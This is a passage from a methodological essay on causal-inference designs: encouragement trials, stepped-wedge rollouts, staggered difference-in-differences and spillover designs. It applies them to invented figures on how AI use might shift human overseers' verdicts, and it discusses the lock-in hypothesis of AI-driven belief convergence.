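The developer should therefore measure hours. Average use in the invented panel rises by 0.30 × 10 + 0.40 × 5 = 5 hours a week, and 3 points divided by 5 hours is 0.6 points per hour, which is correct. But few effects are exactly the same for every hour and every person. Angrist and Imbens worked out what the ratio measures when they differ, and called it the average causal response:

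average causal response = sum over all hours of (weight of the hour × effect of the hour)

weight of an hour = share of overseers pushed past it ÷ the sum of these shares over all hours

An overseer who goes from 5 hours to 10 is pushed past the sixth through tenth hours. The effect of each hour is averaged over the people pushed past it, so someone who adds ten hours counts ten times, someone who adds one hour counts once, and someone whose use doesn't change doesn't count. The formula also requires monotonicity, meaning that encouragement doesn't reduce anyone's hours.

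In the invented panel, the encouragement pushes 30% of overseers past each of the first five hours and 70% past each of the next five. Each early hour therefore gets 6% of the weight in the estimate and each later hour gets 14%, so the hours between 5 and 10 account for 70% of the weight. The developer can calculate these weights by comparing what share of each group reaches each number of hours, and should report them with the estimate.

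They matter most if the effect levels off. Suppose the first two hours add 3 points each and later hours add nothing. Approval then rises by 1.8 points across the panel, entirely among the new users, and the average causal response is 0.36 points per hour. A developer might conclude that 2 hours a week adds less than a point, when it actually adds 6. The yes-or-no measure would give the right answer here, but the developer would have to know the shape of the effect before choosing it. Marshall suggests that researchers may do better relying on the intention-to-treat effect when effects differ greatly between levels.

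Angrist and Imbens applied the method to schooling and pay. American children born early in the year start school older, so they can legally leave with less schooling. In the 1980 census, men born in the first quarter of the year had 0.15 years less schooling than men born in the last quarter and earned 1.3% less a week, which implies a return of about 9% per year of school. That estimate doesn't cover men who would have gone to university whatever their birthday.

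### Is an effect on compliers worth knowing?

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate describes only the people whose behaviour the encouragement changed. Angrist and Imbens won the Nobel Prize in economics primarily for showing that instruments can identify the effect on this group, called the local average treatment effect (LATE), according to *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024). Deaton, who won the prize six years earlier, wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE."

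Deaton imagines that the World Bank wants to know whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Stations help some cities more than others, and the Bank should be trying to understand those differences. Instead, its economists look for an instrument, such as whether the government has named a city a special infrastructure zone. This gives them the average effect for cities that built a station because of this status. The choice of instrument determines which cities are included in that average, whether or not they matter to the Bank's decision, and a different instrument would have given a different average.

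He objects that researchers average over a group they didn't define in advance and so avoid asking why the effect varies. He compares them to people who let a light fall where it may and then claim that whatever it illuminates is what they were looking for. He doesn't object to the effect being local, since many methods have that limitation.

In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replied to an earlier version of the paper. He agrees that the complier effect is often not what researchers set out to learn, and that it is second best to a randomized experiment in which people follow their assignment. But he argues that a credible answer for part of the population is better than an unreliable answer for all of it. For example, some men were too ill to serve in Vietnam whatever their draft number. Because they never served, the lottery could not show how service would have affected their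 earnings, and a more elaborate model would only have replaced the missing data with assumptions.

The complier effect can also be exactly what a decision requires. Imbens notes that compliers are the relevant group if the government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, but may be a poor guide if it is considering a universal draft. For cases like the latter, he recommends reporting the complier effect alongside bounds on the average effect for everyone, and keeping estimates that rest on further assumptions separate.

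The same issue arises with overseers who would never give AI up. In the invented trial of a bonus for abstaining, regular use fell from 95% to 65% and the complier effect was 6 points. The 65% use AI with or without the bonus, so the trial gives no evidence of how they would judge without it. They approve 57% of cases, say, but without AI they might approve anywhere from none to all, so AI's effect on them could be anywhere from −43 to 57 points. AI's effect is also unknown for the 5% of the panel who never use it. If they approve 45% of cases, the average effect on the whole panel could be anywhere from about −28 to 42 points.

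These bounds are too wide to be useful, and they would still include zero if the complier effect were −6. A developer who reported only the bounds would hide good evidence that AI changed some overseers' verdicts, which supports Imbens's view. But readers who saw only the 6-point complier effect might assume it applies to the whole panel, which is close to what worries Deaton.

Which estimate the developer should use depends on the decision. If it is considering offering the same bonus to all its overseers, the compliers are the people whose behaviour would change, and it doesn't need to know about the rest. If it wants to know how far AI has shifted the verdicts it uses for training, most of those verdicts come from non-compliers, and the trial can't estimate AI's effect on them.

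The developer can learn something about how the effect varies by offering bonuses of different sizes. Suppose a small bonus cuts use from 95% to 80% and lowers approval by 0.6 points, while a large one cuts use to 65% and lowers approval by 1.8. The complier effect is 4 points for the small bonus. The large bonus persuades another 15% of people to stop and lowers approval by another 1.2 points, so the effect on those people is 8 points. In this invented case, AI has changed people more if they are harder to persuade to stop. Deaton wants researchers to look for this sort of pattern, and he recommends the economist James Heckman's methods for modeling how people respond to an instrument.

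The trial's data can't show how large the effect is for overseers who refuse any bonus. If the pattern continues, it is more than 8 points, which may be the best available guess. The developer could still randomly vary the slant of these overseers' assistant, but that wouldn't show how they would judge without AI.

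## What does starting overseers at different times add?

The encouragement trial compares verdicts at the end of the year, so it can't show how quickly AI changed them. To measure that, a developer can give each overseer access to AI on a randomly chosen date and use those still waiting as a temporary control group. A permanent random split with several rounds of testing would also show the effect building up, but only for people who all started on the same day. With several starting dates, the developer can check whether AI affects people who start in May and September equally, and nobody has to go without AI permanently.

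Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, because a chart of who has started looks like a staircase. They usually randomize whole clusters, such as clinics. The review *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* describes random dates for individuals as possible but uncommon. A developer might also prefer to start whole teams together, so that teammates have the same tools, but it would then have to analyse the results by team.

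*The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) gives two main reasons for using the design. Researchers may expect the treatment to do more good than harm, which makes it hard to justify withholding it from a control group, or they may be unable to deliver it to everyone at once. The practical reason often applies to AI. A company that can't train all its overseers on a new assistant in one week has to stagger the training anyway, and it can randomize the order with little extra work. The ethical reason is weaker here, because a developer that suspects AI distorts overseers' verdicts should hesitate to run a trial that ends with every overseer exposed.

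### May starters and September starters

Suppose the developer randomly splits the invented panel into two equal groups and divides the year into three four-month periods. Early starters begin using AI in May, at the start of period 2, and late starters begin in September, at the start of period 3. Everyone judges the anchor cases in January and at the end of each period. Background change adds 3 percentage points to approval in every period. AI adds 2 points by the end of an overseer's first period of use and 6 points by the end of the second.

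| Approval (all figures invented) | January | End of period 1 | End of period 2 | End of period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 40% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Late starters | 40% | 43% | 46% | 51% |

As in the earlier examples, the early starters rise by 15 points over the year, 9 from background change and 6 from AI. Between the ends of periods 1 and 2, they rise by 5 points, while the late starters, who are still waiting, rise by 3. The 2-point difference is the correct effect of one period of AI use.

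A social event affects both groups on the same date, while the AI's effect depends on when each group started. If a court ruling in June had made all the overseers in the invented example 4 points more permissive, early starters would have risen by 9 points instead of 5 and late starters by 7 instead of 3, so the difference would still be 2.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between groups in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, of the same group before and after it starts. Vertical comparisons keep the benefit of random assignment, but horizontal ones need a correction for background change. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017) report in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* that a significant number of published trials had major flaws, such as failing to adjust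 for trends over time.

### How a 2-point rise becomes a 2-point fall

The late starters get AI in period 3, and the developer might want to estimate its effect on them too. Nobody is still waiting for AI by then, and using the early starters as the control group because their access doesn't change in period 3 would get the direction of the effect wrong. Late starters' approval rises by 5 points in that period and early starters' by 7, so subtracting gives −2, which would mean that AI made the late starters stricter. AI actually raised their approval by 2 points.

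The error arises because AI is still changing the early starters. Of their 7-point rise, 3 points are background change and 4 are the AI effect growing from 2 points to 6. Subtracting all 7 removes the background change but also subtracts 4 points of AI effect from the late starters' 2. If the effect had stayed at 2 points after the first period, the early starters would have risen by only 3 points and the comparison would have been correct.

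Few researchers would make this comparison deliberately, but a standard method makes it for them. In a two-way fixed-effects regression, they fit

approval = level of the group + level of the period + θ × (1 if the group uses AI, 0 if not)

The group levels allow for lasting differences between groups, the period levels allow for background change, and θ should be the effect of AI. In the invented example, θ comes out as exactly 0.

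Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explained such results by showing that θ is a weighted average of every possible comparison of two groups over two periods. The invented panel has only two such comparisons, with equal weights, and the average of 2 and −2 is 0. Another way to see the problem is to write θ in terms of the true effects:

θ = 1 × 2 (early starters, period 2) − ½ × 6 (early starters, period 3) + ½ × 2 (late starters, period 3) = 0

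The largest effect has a negative weight. If AI had changed the early starters by 8 points instead of 6 by the end of the year, θ would have fallen to −1, and the developer would have concluded that AI makes overseers stricter.

The regression gives a sensible average if the effect differs between groups but stays constant over time within each group. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) says that assuming a constant effect over time is often implausible. It would be an odd assumption in a study of value drift, which the developer is running partly to find out whether drift builds up.

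Many stepped-wedge trials use a related model from *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, by Hussey and Hughes (2007). It also has a level for each period and assumes a single effect that starts immediately and stays constant, but it treats the differences between groups as random. In the invented example, its estimate would lie between 0 and 2, depending on how much the groups seem to differ for other reasons, which is far below the 6 points that AI adds by the second period of use.

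The problem also occurs with real data. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) studied US states that raised their minimum wages at different times and found that comparisons with states that had already raised theirs pulled the overall estimate below the one from valid comparisons.

### Comparing only with people still waiting

The remedy is to stop using people who have already started as controls. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each starting group at each date:

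ATT(g, t) = average of Y(g) − Y(0) at date t, among people who start at date g

Here Y(g) is a person's outcome at date t if they start at g, and Y(0) is their outcome if they never start. To estimate the effect, researchers take the change in group g since the last date before it started and subtract the change over the same period among people who haven't started yet.

Suppose the developer adds a third group of the same size to the invented panel and makes it wait until the year is over. Its approval is 43%, 46% and 49% at the ends of the three periods. The developer can now estimate all three effects correctly:

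| Effect (all figures invented) | Change in starters | Change in people still waiting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters, first period of use | 48 − 43 = 5 | 46 − 43 = 3 | 2 |
| Early starters, second period of use | 55 − 43 = 12 | 49 − 43 = 6 | 6 |
| Late starters, first period of use | 51 − 46 = 5 | 49 − 46 = 3 | 2 |

Adding the third group doesn't fix the two-way regression, which now gives 2 points. The average of the three effects is 3.3 points, but the regression gives no weight to the early starters' second period of use.

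The developer can then average the separate effects in different ways, depending on the question. Averaging by time since each overseer started gives 2 points for the first period of use and 6 for the second, which would help the developer decide when to rotate overseers out. Averaging by calendar date would show whether AI had more influence in some months than in others. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to the minimum wage and teenage employment and reached qualitatively different conclusions from those of the two-way regression.

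Researchers have also used staggered starts to study AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) groups open-source software projects by when they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, and reports faster development in the short term but more complex code in the long term. A single average would hide this difference. But the projects weren't randomly assigned their adoption dates, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for existing differences between projects.

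Callaway and Sant'Anna drop anyone who has started treatment by the first round of data, because those people were never observed without it and can't serve as controls. This could exclude most of a panel of overseers. If 95% of them already use some chatbot, the developer can stagger the arrival of a new assistant, but the trial will then measure what the new assistant adds to their existing chatbot use.

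### What random dates add

Callaway and Sant'Anna assume parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment the groups would have changed by the same amount on average. They also allow a weaker version, in which this need hold only among people with similar recorded characteristics. Neither version requires random start dates. If the dates are random, though, the groups should also have the same average level of approval before anyone starts, apart from chance, so researchers can rely on more than parallel trends.

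Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, use this to get more precise estimates. With one group that has started and one still waiting, their estimate is

(difference between the groups after the start) − β × (difference between the groups before the start)

Setting β to 1 compares the groups' changes, as in the examples above, and setting it to 0 ignores the earlier verdicts. When start dates are random, any fixed β gives the right answer on average, so researchers can choose the value that minimizes chance error. The best value depends on how well earlier verdicts predict later ones.

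Suppose the early starters in the invented example happen to be 1 point more permissive than the late starters before anyone uses AI, and half of such a difference usually persists until the next test. After one period of AI use, the gap between the groups is 2.5 points. Ignoring the earlier gap gives an estimated effect of 2.5 points, subtracting all of it gives 1.5, and subtracting half gives the correct answer, 2. Researchers don't know the best fraction to subtract, β, in advance, but they can estimate it from the data, which works well in large samples.

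Random starting dates also allow a simple test of whether chance could explain the estimate. The developer can reshuffle the dates among the overseers on a computer many times and recalculate the estimate each time. If few shuffles produce an estimate as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test is exact, even in a small panel, for the hypothesis that AI affected none of the overseers.

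Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a training programme that taught Chicago police officers to emphasise respect, neutrality and openness. The department had assigned training dates at random, and the data covered 5,537 officers over six years. An earlier study had reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but its analysis had mistakenly ignored the different sizes of the groups trained each month. A corrected analysis, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, found no significant effect on complaints but couldn't rule out a fall as large as 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's method, which is more precise, ruled out falls of more than 13%.

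The results for use of force were less clear. The estimates suggested a fall of 15 to 20%, but the confidence intervals ran from almost nothing to about 30%. Officers may also have volunteered for training before their assigned date, especially towards the end, and the data recorded only when each officer was trained. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out officers trained in the final year, the estimates shrank and were no longer statistically significant. A developer should therefore record both the assigned date and the actual one. If keen overseers start early, the developer can still compare groups by assigned date, which gives an intention-to-treat effect of the dates.

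### Facebook's arrival, college by college

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a staggered start that no researcher had arranged. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread from college to college before it admitted the general public. The study combined Facebook's arrival dates with surveys of American students, and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had received Facebook with changes at other colleges over the same period. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health was harming their academic work. Further evidence suggested that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

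This is a useful precedent for AI because Facebook also spread quickly while many other things were changing. A nationwide rise in anxiety would have affected colleges with and without Facebook alike. The study also measured the effect of Facebook's arrival on whole colleges, including students who never opened an account, which is closer to what happens when an entire team of overseers gets AI.

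But Facebook didn't choose colleges at random, and the early ones tended to be more selective. Braghieri and his co-authors therefore had to assume parallel trends. A constant difference between selective and less selective colleges cancels out when researchers compare changes, but a difference in trends biases the comparison. Suppose overseers in the invented panel had picked their own dates, and the early starters were already growing more permissive by 5 points a period and the late starters by 3. Comparing their changes in period 2 would give 4 points instead of 2.

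Researchers can check whether the groups' outcomes moved in parallel before anyone started. Braghieri and his co-authors found no sign of diverging trends before Facebook arrived, which makes their assumption of parallel trends more credible. Roth and Sant'Anna caution that such tests may miss real violations. Groups that moved together can also separate later, for example if an economic shock affects selective colleges differently from others.

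Whether trends are parallel can also depend on the scale of measurement. If approval rises from 40% to 44% in one group and from 80% to 84% in another, the trends are parallel in percentage points but not in log-odds, where the rises are 0.16 and 0.27. Random start dates avoid this problem, because groups that are alike at the outset should follow the same path on any scale.

### After the last group starts

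In a standard stepped-wedge trial everyone has AI by the end, so no valid control group remains. In the two-group version of the invented trial, the final gap between early and late starters is 4 points. This gap is the effect of two periods of use minus the effect of one, so it doesn't by itself show the full effect of two periods.

The developer could add the 2 points it measured in period 2 and get the correct 6. This works only if the first period of AI use has the same effect in September as it had in May. Otherwise, the developer needs some people who still haven't started using AI at the final test. It could start the last group a day after that test, so every overseer would still get AI eventually.

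The lack of a waiting group also makes a steadily growing AI effect hard to tell from a trend. Suppose, with new invented figures, that approval rises by 5 points in every period in both groups, both before and after they start. Two explanations fit these figures. The more natural one is that background change adds 5 points a period and AI has no effect. The other is that background change adds 3 points a period and a steadily growing AI effect adds 2, both before and after the start date. The AI effect could begin early because overseers who know their date may begin to change before it arrives, by reading about AI or trying a chatbot at home.

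Both explanations fit each group's path because

time since start = calendar time − starting date

Each calendar period also moves a group one period forward relative to its start. The developer can therefore shift any constant amount per period from background change to the AI effect, and adjust the groups' starting levels to match, without changing the predicted verdicts.

Either of two further facts would settle the matter. If the developer can rule out effects before overseers start using AI, the 5-point rises in those earlier periods must be background change, and AI has added nothing. If a group with no starting date rises by only 3 points a period, the other 2 points come from AI or from expecting to get it.

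Random assignment also helps, provided the analysis uses it. If AI added 2 points a period, late starters would always be one period behind, so their approval rate would be 2 points lower than that of early starters. They could match the early starters, as they do here, only if they had been 2 points more permissive to begin with. Chance could easily produce that initial difference in a trial with six teams, but not in one with thousands of randomly assigned overseers. A regression that fits a separate level for each group doesn't use this evidence.

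### Starting before the start

Effects that appear before the starting date can bias the estimate even without a steady trend. In the original invented panel, overseers who know they will get AI next period might start practising, raising their approval by 1 point in the period before they begin. Early starters would then go from 44% in period 1 to 48% in period 2, and late starters, who practise in period 2, would go from 43% to 47%. Both groups would rise by 4 points, so the estimated effect of AI would be zero instead of 2 points.

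The developer can reduce this risk by telling overseers their dates only a few days ahead. If it has to announce them earlier, it can treat the announcement as the start, as Roth and Sant'Anna suggest, as long as people can't have reacted before it. It would then estimate the combined effect of expecting AI and using it, and would have fewer people left as controls. People still waiting might also change because their colleagues already use AI, and hiding the dates wouldn't prevent that.

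### Taking AI away again

Overseers who stop using AI can't serve as new controls if its effect on them lasts. Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that nobody returns to the untreated state, reasoning that people don't "forget" the treatment. Suppose the developer withdrew AI from half of the invented early starters at the end of period 2, and the 2-point effect lasted. These former users would approve 51% of cases at the end of period 3. Late starters, with one period of AI use, would also approve 51%, so a developer who counted the former users as unexposed would find no effect.

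Random withdrawal is much more useful for testing whether drift lasts. If former users return to 49%, the approval rate of people who never started, AI's effect on them was temporary. If their rate is still 51% at least four months after they stopped, value drift is a better explanation, though the developer would still have to check whether they had learned new facts or become more lenient.

### When the model changes in the middle of the trial

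An update to the AI model can change the treatment during the trial. Everyone already using the model gets the new version on the same calendar date, regardless of when they started. If researchers study only people who use AI, the update's effects are hard to distinguish from those of a social event.

Suppose an update at the start of period 3 adds 2 points to the approval of everyone using AI in the invented panel. Early starters then finish the year at 57% and late starters at 53%, so the gap between them is still 4 points. Without a waiting group, a developer who assumed that first-time use still adds 2 points would mistake the update's 2 points for background change and estimate the effect on early starters as 6 points, when it is now 8.

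The third group, still waiting for AI, is at 49%. Compared with that group, the effect is now 8 points for the early starters and 4 for the late starters. The late starters have had AI for only one period, and the early starters' effect after one period was just 2 points. Since random assignment made the groups alike, the extra 2 points must come from the date rather than from how long people had used AI. This comparison would be impossible with a single starting date, because everyone would have spent their first period using the old model, before the update.

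If overseers respond to AI differently after an update, the cause could be the update or something else that happened that month, such as a scandal about chatbots. The developer could check by keeping a random half of users on the old version and comparing them with those who get the new one. This requires access to a fixed version of the model. One of the experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues had lost access to an earlier version after an update.

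An update that reaches people at different times would distort the comparison more. If early starters had older accounts and got the new model a month before late starters, the gap between the groups would widen for a reason unrelated to how long they had used AI. The developer should log which model version was used in every session, and either release updates to all groups on the same day or randomize who gets them first.

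## Can AI be separated from background change if it also alters the background?

Comparing two randomly assigned halves of a panel removes any change that affects both equally. But AI may also change people who don't use it, and the comparison then removes part of AI's effect too.

Approval among non-users in the invented panel rose by 9 percentage points over the year. The comparison counts all 9 points as background change, but some of them may still come from AI. A non-user may sit next to someone who talks through every case with a chatbot, read news that a journalist drafted with one, or follow guidelines that her manager wrote with one. If AI had raised everyone's approval by 3 points in these ways, users and non-users would still differ by 6 points, and the developer would miss those 3 points.

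The comparison can also overstate how much AI raised approval. If non-users disliked their colleagues' reliance on AI and became stricter in response, the gap between the groups would widen.

### Secret users and influenced non-users

An overseer in the no-AI group may secretly use a chatbot, which researchers call contamination. Or she may follow the rule but pick up attitudes from people who use AI. This is spillover, where one person's AI use affects another person's verdicts.

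If researchers can measure secret use, they can correct for it as in an encouragement trial, by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in actual use. This doesn't correct for spillover, because the non-users who were influenced didn't use AI themselves. Six points may be the right estimate for the effect of an overseer's own use, but it leaves out what she absorbed from others. To measure that, the developer has to compare non-users whose colleagues use AI with non-users whose colleagues don't.

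### Own use, colleagues' use and the remainder

Suppose the developer randomly chooses some offices to go without AI. In the other offices, it randomly assigns half the overseers to use AI. Over the year, approval rises by 15 points among the users, 9 among the non-users beside them, and 5 in the offices without AI. With these invented figures, the users' rise splits into three parts:

15 points = 6 (own use) + 4 (colleagues' use) + 5 (everything else)

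Average approval in the invented panel rose by 12 points in offices where half the people use AI, but by only 5 in offices without AI. AI therefore accounts for at least 7 of the 12 points, unless its wider influence on society lowered approval. Without the AI-free offices for comparison, AI seemed to account for only 3.

Spillovers of this size occur in real trials. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (Basse and Feller, 2017) examines a programme in Philadelphia that mailed parents of at-risk students a record of their child's absences. In households with several eligible students, the letters covered only one, chosen at random. The other students' attendance also improved, by roughly 60 to 80% as much as that of the students covered. A comparison within households would therefore have found only 20 to 40% of the letters' full effect on the students they covered.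 Counting the spillover cut the estimated cost of an extra day at school from about $5 to about $3.

The 6–4–5 split depends on several assumptions. The developer has to choose the AI-free offices at random, or those offices might be the ones whose managers were already strict. Overseers also must not influence people in other offices. Vaccine researchers often make a similar assumption because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. They assume that people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. If overseers in different offices share a group chat, some of AI's influence reaches the AI-free offices, and the 4-point estimate of spillover is too low.

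Secret AI use in the AI-free offices would have a similar effect. If a tenth of the overseers there used AI at home and rose by 6 points as a result, their own use would account for 0.6 points of the remaining 5, plus whatever they passed on to colleagues.

The 4 points also measure only the effect on non-users. Users may learn less from colleagues because they have already seen the same arguments from a chatbot. The 6 points are therefore the added effect of an overseer's own use when half the office uses AI, and might not apply to someone who is the only user.

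### Varying the share of users

To learn how spillover grows with the share of overseers using AI, the developer can randomize in two stages. It first randomly assigns each office a share of users, then randomly chooses which overseers will use AI. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022) describes a trial of this kind in India. The researchers assigned 436 villages to have 90%, 70% or 50% of households offered enrolment in a national hospital insurance scheme, chose the households at random, and surveyed the households about 18 months later.

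Comparing households without the offer across these villages shows how they fare when more of their neighbours have it. But at least half the households in every village got the offer, so the comparison can't show the effect of raising that share from zero to half. A developer whose offices all have some AI would face the same problem.

The next table extends the invented example to four shares of users.

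| Share of office using AI (all figures invented) | Users' rise | Non-users' rise | Gap | Office average minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – | 0 |
| 25% | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 15 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 75% | 16 | 11 | 5 | 9.75 |

As AI spreads through an office, its effect on the office average more than doubles, but the gap between users and non-users shrinks from 7 points to 5 because non-users pick up more of AI's influence from their colleagues. A developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that this influence was weakening.

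Kim (2020), in *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance*, found a similar pattern in a subsidy programme for insecticide-treated bed nets. Households that bought a net in the first phase were 37 percentage points more likely to buy one in the second if none of their neighbours had been expected to buy early, but hardly more likely if all of them had. The estimated effect was near zero when the analysis ignored neighbours. The figures come from a model of how households make decisions, and the evidence for the later spillover was statistically weak.

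Jiang and colleagues also assume that only the number of treated people in a group matters, not who they are. That could easily be wrong in an office, where one team leader who uses AI might influence verdicts more than five new recruits who do.

### Private encouragement

The developer may be unable to decide who uses AI, even within an office. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (Kang and Imbens, 2016) combines two-stage randomization with encouragement. The developer picks two encouragement rates, such as 20% and 80%, and randomly assigns one to each office. It then encourages each overseer with that probability.

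The encouragement has to be private, so that each overseer's choice about whether to use AI depends only on her own encouragement. Kang and Imbens cite a study in rural China where the school principal told students privately about a financial aid offer. A notice urged them not to discuss it with anyone but the principal and their guardians. Exclusion also has to hold across the whole office, meaning that encouraging one overseer can affect a colleague's verdicts only by changing who uses AI.

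If there are also no defiers, the usual ratio gives the effect of compliers' own use, as long as the developer compares encouraged and unencouraged overseers in offices with the same rate. Colleagues' influence doesn't distort the result, because both groups work among about the same share of users.

Measuring spillover is harder. The developer could compare unencouraged overseers in the 20% offices with those in the 80% offices. But 40% of unencouraged overseers in the invented encouragement trial use AI, so the comparison would mix spillover on users with spillover on non-users. If nobody could use AI without encouragement, the comparison would show only how colleagues' use affects non-users.

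The difference would also be small. If 70% of encouraged overseers use AI and 40% of the others do, total use is 46% in the 20% offices and 64% in the 80% offices. Suppose spillover is proportional to colleagues' use and adds 4 points to approval when half of them use AI. The 18-point difference in use would then change approval by about 1.4 points.

### When a colleague passes on the offer

Encouragement will often affect people who weren't assigned it. An overseer given a free subscription may tell the person at the next desk, who then signs up too. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Vazquez-Bare, 2021) analyses what the ratio measures in this case, using pairs such as spouses or roommates. It adds two types of people to the always-takers, never-takers and compliers. Social-interaction compliers take up the treatment if either partner is encouraged, while group compliers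 do so only if both are.

Suppose the invented panel works in randomly matched pairs. It is 40% always-takers, 30% never-takers, 20% ordinary compliers and 10% social-interaction compliers. An overseer's own AI use adds 6 points to her approval rate, and her partner's use adds 4. The developer compares overseers who were the only one in their pair to get the encouragement with overseers in pairs where neither got it.

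AI use is 70% in the first group and 40% in the second. The 30-point difference in own use raises approval by 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 points. But the encouragement also leads 10% of partners to start using AI, which adds 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points. The ratio is

(1.8 + 0.4) ÷ 0.30 = 7.3 points

This ratio differs from both the 6-point effect of own use and the 10-point effect of both people using AI. Vazquez-Bare shows that it generally combines direct and spillover effects with weights that sum to more than one. Here they sum to about 1.23. The excess comes from always-takers and never-takers whose partners start using AI because of the encouragement. These people's verdicts change but their own AI use doesn't, so they affect the ratio's numerator but not its denominator.

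A ratio with these weights may fall outside the range of the effects that go into it, unlike an ordinary average. Even the intention-to-treat effect becomes hard to interpret, because it could be zero if a person's own use and a partner's use changed verdicts in opposite directions.

The developer can check whether people pass the offer on to others by looking at AI use among overseers who got no encouragement. In the invented pairs, 50% of them use AI if their partner got the encouragement, and 40% if the partner didn't. If there were no difference and encouragement affected only the recipient's AI use, the weights would sum to one and the ratio would again give the effect of compliers' own use. The developer could instead block AI for everyone who wasn't encouraged, but that would require control over access that it lacks.

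### AI that learns from the people it influences

Even overseers in AI-free offices live in a society that uses AI. Some of their 5-point rise in the hypothetical example may come from AI-written articles, or from friends whose opinions changed after talking to a chatbot.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this influence could build up. Developers train AI on people's beliefs and preferences, and the AI repeats them to its users. Developers then train the next version on data from people the previous one influenced. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop reduces the diversity of beliefs and could leave a whole population stuck with false ones.

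In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. People keep taking their own noisy measurements, but they also hear the AI's estimate, and the AI hears theirs. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and people multiply the AI's by λ₂. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though it already contains their own opinions, so the same evidence counts repeatedly. The group never settles on the true value if

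(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which borrowed confidence is multiplied each time it goes from the AI to the people and back. If this factor is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new measurements, which accumulate only at a steady rate, so early errors persist. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust others less in larger groups, and that fact-checking could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

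In this model, everyone's beliefs shift together, so comparing people at the end would show little difference, even though the AI had helped to mislead them all. But the quantity has a true value, so the model describes mistaken beliefs better than changed values.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a language model played people with opinions on four controversial topics. Another copy played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The feedback loop can therefore occur among language models told to trust an expert, but people may respond differently.

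The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website over about a year. The concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages became less diverse over time among people talking to GPT-4, but more diverse among people talking to the cheaper GPT-3.5.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If other influences change smoothly, a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the switch caused it. Economists call this method a regression kink design. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three dates. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six estimated effects of version changes were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

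The bends are some evidence that new versions changed what people wrote. They are weaker evidence for the loop, because versions differ in more than their training on newer human data. A model that got better at some tasks could also attract different questions. Everyone using a given model switched at once, leaving no comparison group on the old version, so another event at the same time could have caused the bends. Users may also raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot without changing their moral views.

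Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They recommend randomized trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such a trial could measure how the altered answers affect their readers, but not how much AI has already changed everyone in the trial.

### Why no trial can divide the last 5 points

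The average rise in any group of overseers can be written as

rise = B + S + E

B is the change that would have happened in a society without AI. S is the change that AI causes by influencing society at large. E is the effect of whatever the trial assigns, such as an overseer's own AI use or her colleagues'. In the invented offices, E is 10 points for users, 4 for the non-users beside them and 0 in the AI-free offices.

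Random assignment makes B and S the same on average in every group, apart from chance. When the developer subtracts one group's rise from another's, B and S cancel, leaving only the difference in E.

The AI-free offices show that B + S = 5, but the trial can't determine B and S separately because different splits would produce the same results. B could be 5 and S 0, if society would have changed just as much without AI, or B could be 1 and S 4. B could even be 8 and S −3, if AI's influence on society made overseers stricter and partly hid a larger trend.

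Recruiting more overseers would measure the 5 points more precisely but wouldn't divide them. Adding doses wouldn't help because S is the same at every dose. Random starting dates wouldn't help either, because AI's influence on society doesn't depend on when a particular overseer starts. A trial can estimate what users would have done without AI because it has many similar people to compare, but there is only one society, and it already has AI.

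This limit applies only to influences that reach every group equally. If the developer blocked AI-written articles on a random half of work computers, it could measure the effect of seeing them on those computers. It could also measure more spillover by randomizing larger units, such as whole towns, though few developers could keep AI out of a town. If overseers' scores rose by 3 points in AI-free towns instead of 5, then 2 of the 5 points would be spillover within towns. The other 3 could still include the influence of national news and politics.

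### Evidence from outside the trial

Verdicts from before chatbots became common would help. If overseers had judged the same anchor cases then, and approval had risen by 3 points a year, the developer might estimate B as 3 and S as 2. This assumes that the old trend would have continued, but trends can reverse, as American support for same-sex marriage did. A forecast based on the old trend could easily be wrong by more than the 2 points attributed to S.

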